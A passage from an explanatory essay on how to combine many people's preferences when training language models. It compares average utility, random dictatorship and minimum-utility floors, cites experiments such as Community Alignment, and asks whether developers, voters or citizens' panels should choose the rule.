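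More than 70% of the time, people preferred the selected statements to those of a model that had only been prompted. But in a separate experiment, the researchers compared different aggregation rules and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating, so trying to protect the least satisfied member did not measurably help that member.

This null result doesn't show that the rules are interchangeable. All the drafts were attempts at consensus, so the one with the highest average rating may often have had the highest minimum too. The system also used the rule only to choose among finished drafts. The choice between X, Y and Z matters because each summary is bad for somebody, but 16 similar compromises may not offer such a choice.

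Later work has mostly calculated what the rules would do, rather than training a language model with them. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the real choices of 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment to estimate how much each of them valued 15 features of a response. A random dictatorship would deliver 26% less average utility than the best achievable. In their other datasets, the loss ranged from 16% for kidney allocation to 42% for trolley problems, where people disagreed more.

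Maximising average utility, pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than a model that chose at random. Guaranteeing each annotator a minimum utility prevented this but lowered the average, and most of the loss came from accommodating a few people. These results depend on how the researchers put different people's utilities on a common scale. They inferred strength of preference from how predictably people chose, so careful annotators count as caring more than careless ones.

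The sortition experiment by Sana, Wu and Wells trained models on real people's labels, but it compared ways of weighting the labellers and measured the results against written principles. It does not show whether users would notice the difference between an assistant that maximises their average utility and one that protects the worst-off users.

### Who should choose the rule

Some of this is technical. If a method can score an output above one that everybody prefers, the developer should fix it, whatever their view of fairness. The developer can also calculate what a rule sacrifices, such as the 0.12 of average utility that the department loses by choosing Z over Y, but mathematics can't determine whether protecting phone readers justifies that loss.

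Developers have reasons to make this choice themselves. They are responsible for the product, see how people misuse it, and can correct a bad decision quickly. Users who dislike the result can sometimes switch to a competitor. But users can't easily object to a rule they don't know exists, and people affected by someone else's assistant can't protect themselves by switching. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them. They add that pooled RLHF already sets weights implicitly through the selection of labellers, and they treat who should decide as a question for governance.

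Letting the public vote on the rule doesn't avoid the problem, because the vote needs a rule too. If staff know which summary each rule would pick, 70% of them will support whichever rule picks X. The result could be different if they voted before knowing whether they would attend the meetings, miss them or read about them on a phone. Someone with the average colleague's chance of being in each group would expect 0.50 from X and 0.62 from Y, and a very cautious person might choose Z. A citizens' panel could approximate this by choosing the rule for a whole class of decisions before seeing the results of particular cases.

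Different decisions may also need different rules. Average utility is a reasonable basis for choosing the default length of an email, where nobody loses much and users can change the setting. It is a worse basis for a forum's moderation policy, where the same minority could be harmed every day and a floor on each user's utility would protect them.

Before labels can be combined, someone has to decide whose preferences to include. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some group members' opinions out of the process, those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. They could report their disagreement because they were taking part, unlike the customer who receives a curt email or the patient who doesn't get the kidney.
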